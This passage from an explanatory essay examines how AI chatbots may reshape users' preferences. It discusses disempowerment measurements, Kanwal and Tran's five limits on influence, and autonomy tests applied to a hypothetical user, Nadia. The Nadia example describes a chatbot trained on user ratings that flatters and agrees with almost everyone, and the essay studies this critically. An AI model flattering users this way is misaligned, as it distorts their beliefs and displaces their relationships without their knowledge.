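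For this reason the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm. They found signs that distorted beliefs had taken hold in 0.048 per cent of the 1.5 million conversations, and that people had acted against their values in 0.018 per cent. They found no confirmed case of a distorted value judgement, but their method could detect one only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation. People whose values had changed most thoroughly would be the least likely to do this.

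### Governing the process instead

Sharma and colleagues assume that people have deeper values of their own, which an AI could displace. Kanwal and Tran doubt that people ever have ready-made preferences. They cite experiments in which people judged a medical treatment more favourably when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate, and others in which people came to value an option more after choosing it. If preferences always develop through interaction with other people, tools and institutions, people have no original, uninfluenced preferences for an AI to corrupt. The useful question is then which kinds of influence to allow.

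They propose five limits on what an AI system may do:

- Inner coherence: it may not drive a person's short-term wants, goals, commitments and values into lasting conflict.
- Reflective endorsement: it may not lead people down a path they will reject when they look back.
- Bounded influence: it may not move preferences too far, or too fast, from a baseline.
- Epistemic integrity: it may not increase the factual errors on which preferences rest.
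- Empowerment: when it is unsure what a person wants, it should keep that person's options open.

The limit on factual errors is the most practical, because a regulator can enforce a rule against deceiving people without a theory of the true self. Some other criteria bring back the problems they were meant to avoid. Reflective endorsement relies on the person's judgement after the AI has influenced them. Bounded influence needs a baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest this might be a human tutor for an educational system and minimal intervention elsewhere, though they admit that a baseline of no intervention works badly for someone whose existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination.

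Their formula for bounded influence limits how far a person's expected preferences can be from the baseline at each moment, as well as the sum of those distances over time. They intend the limit at each moment to prevent rapid change, but a system could move someone all the way to that limit in a single step.

Kanwal and Tran themselves report that choosing an option changes people's preferences mostly when those preferences were weak or uncertain, so their evidence does not show that all preferences are equally easy to change. The New Haven deliberative poll found a similar pattern in political opinions. Someone who has cared for decades about staying close to her family already has a preference that an AI could displace, even if other people helped her form it.

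### A user who prefers an AI confidant

Suppose a woman called Nadia used to tell her sister about her troubles. After a year of evening conversations with a chatbot, she would rather tell the chatbot. It answers at two in the morning and never loses patience, and she believes it understands her better than anyone. She does not know that its maker trained it on users' ratings and that, as a result, it agrees with almost everybody.

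The 28-day study of ChatGPT by Shi and colleagues gives a rough idea of whether the chatbot caused Nadia's preference. At the end of the study, 43.2 per cent of the personal group and 19.0 per cent of the non-personal group would choose an AI. Taken at face value, these figures imply that at least 56 per cent of the people in the personal group who would choose an AI owed this preference to their conversations. Subtracting the difference between the groups on the first day lowers the minimum to about 30 per cent. Neither figure shows whether Nadia is one of these people. Her sister might have moved abroad that year, for example, and Nadia could then have looked for a new confidant anyway.

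To compare the tests, suppose the chatbot did cause her preference. In a second version of the story, a candid chatbot tells her how its maker trained it, disagrees with her when it has reason to, and encourages her to keep calling her sister. In both versions, she ends up with the same preference and is glad to have it.

| Test | Flattering chatbot | Candid chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt: does she want to have this preference? | Passes | Passes |
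| Christman: does she accept how it arose? | Fails if she feels cheated on learning about the flattery | Passes |
| Williams: does she have reasons that do not depend on the chatbot? | Her belief that it understands her fails, but its availability at night is a good reason | Passes if she has checked its advice against other people's |
| Trusted baseline: initial preferences | Warning | Warning |
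| Trusted baseline: preferences without the chatbot | Warning | Warning |
| Rating of the transcript | Attachment, and some risk of distorted beliefs | Perhaps attachment |
| Kanwal and Tran's limits | Breaks epistemic integrity | Depends on the baseline |

Neither Frankfurt's test nor the trusted baselines can distinguish the two chatbots, because the test depends only on what Nadia wants now and the baselines measure only how far she has moved. A rater would see the flattery in a transcript, but the scheme Sharma and colleagues used treats attachment as something that may increase the risk of harm, not as harm in itself. Williams's test helps by separating her belief about being understood, which she could check, from her liking for company at night, which needs no justification.

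Christman's test comes closest to what most people would want to know about Nadia, but its result depends on her reaction. If a year of the chatbot agreeing with her has made her think that a good listener should always agree, she may not object when she learns about the training. Somebody other than the chatbot should explain the training to her, and she should have some weeks without the chatbot before she answers. If she then rejected the preference, that would be strong evidence that it had not been her own, while keeping it would be weaker evidence that it was. Even so, anyone who still wanted to overrule her would need a better reason than that an AI had changed her mind.
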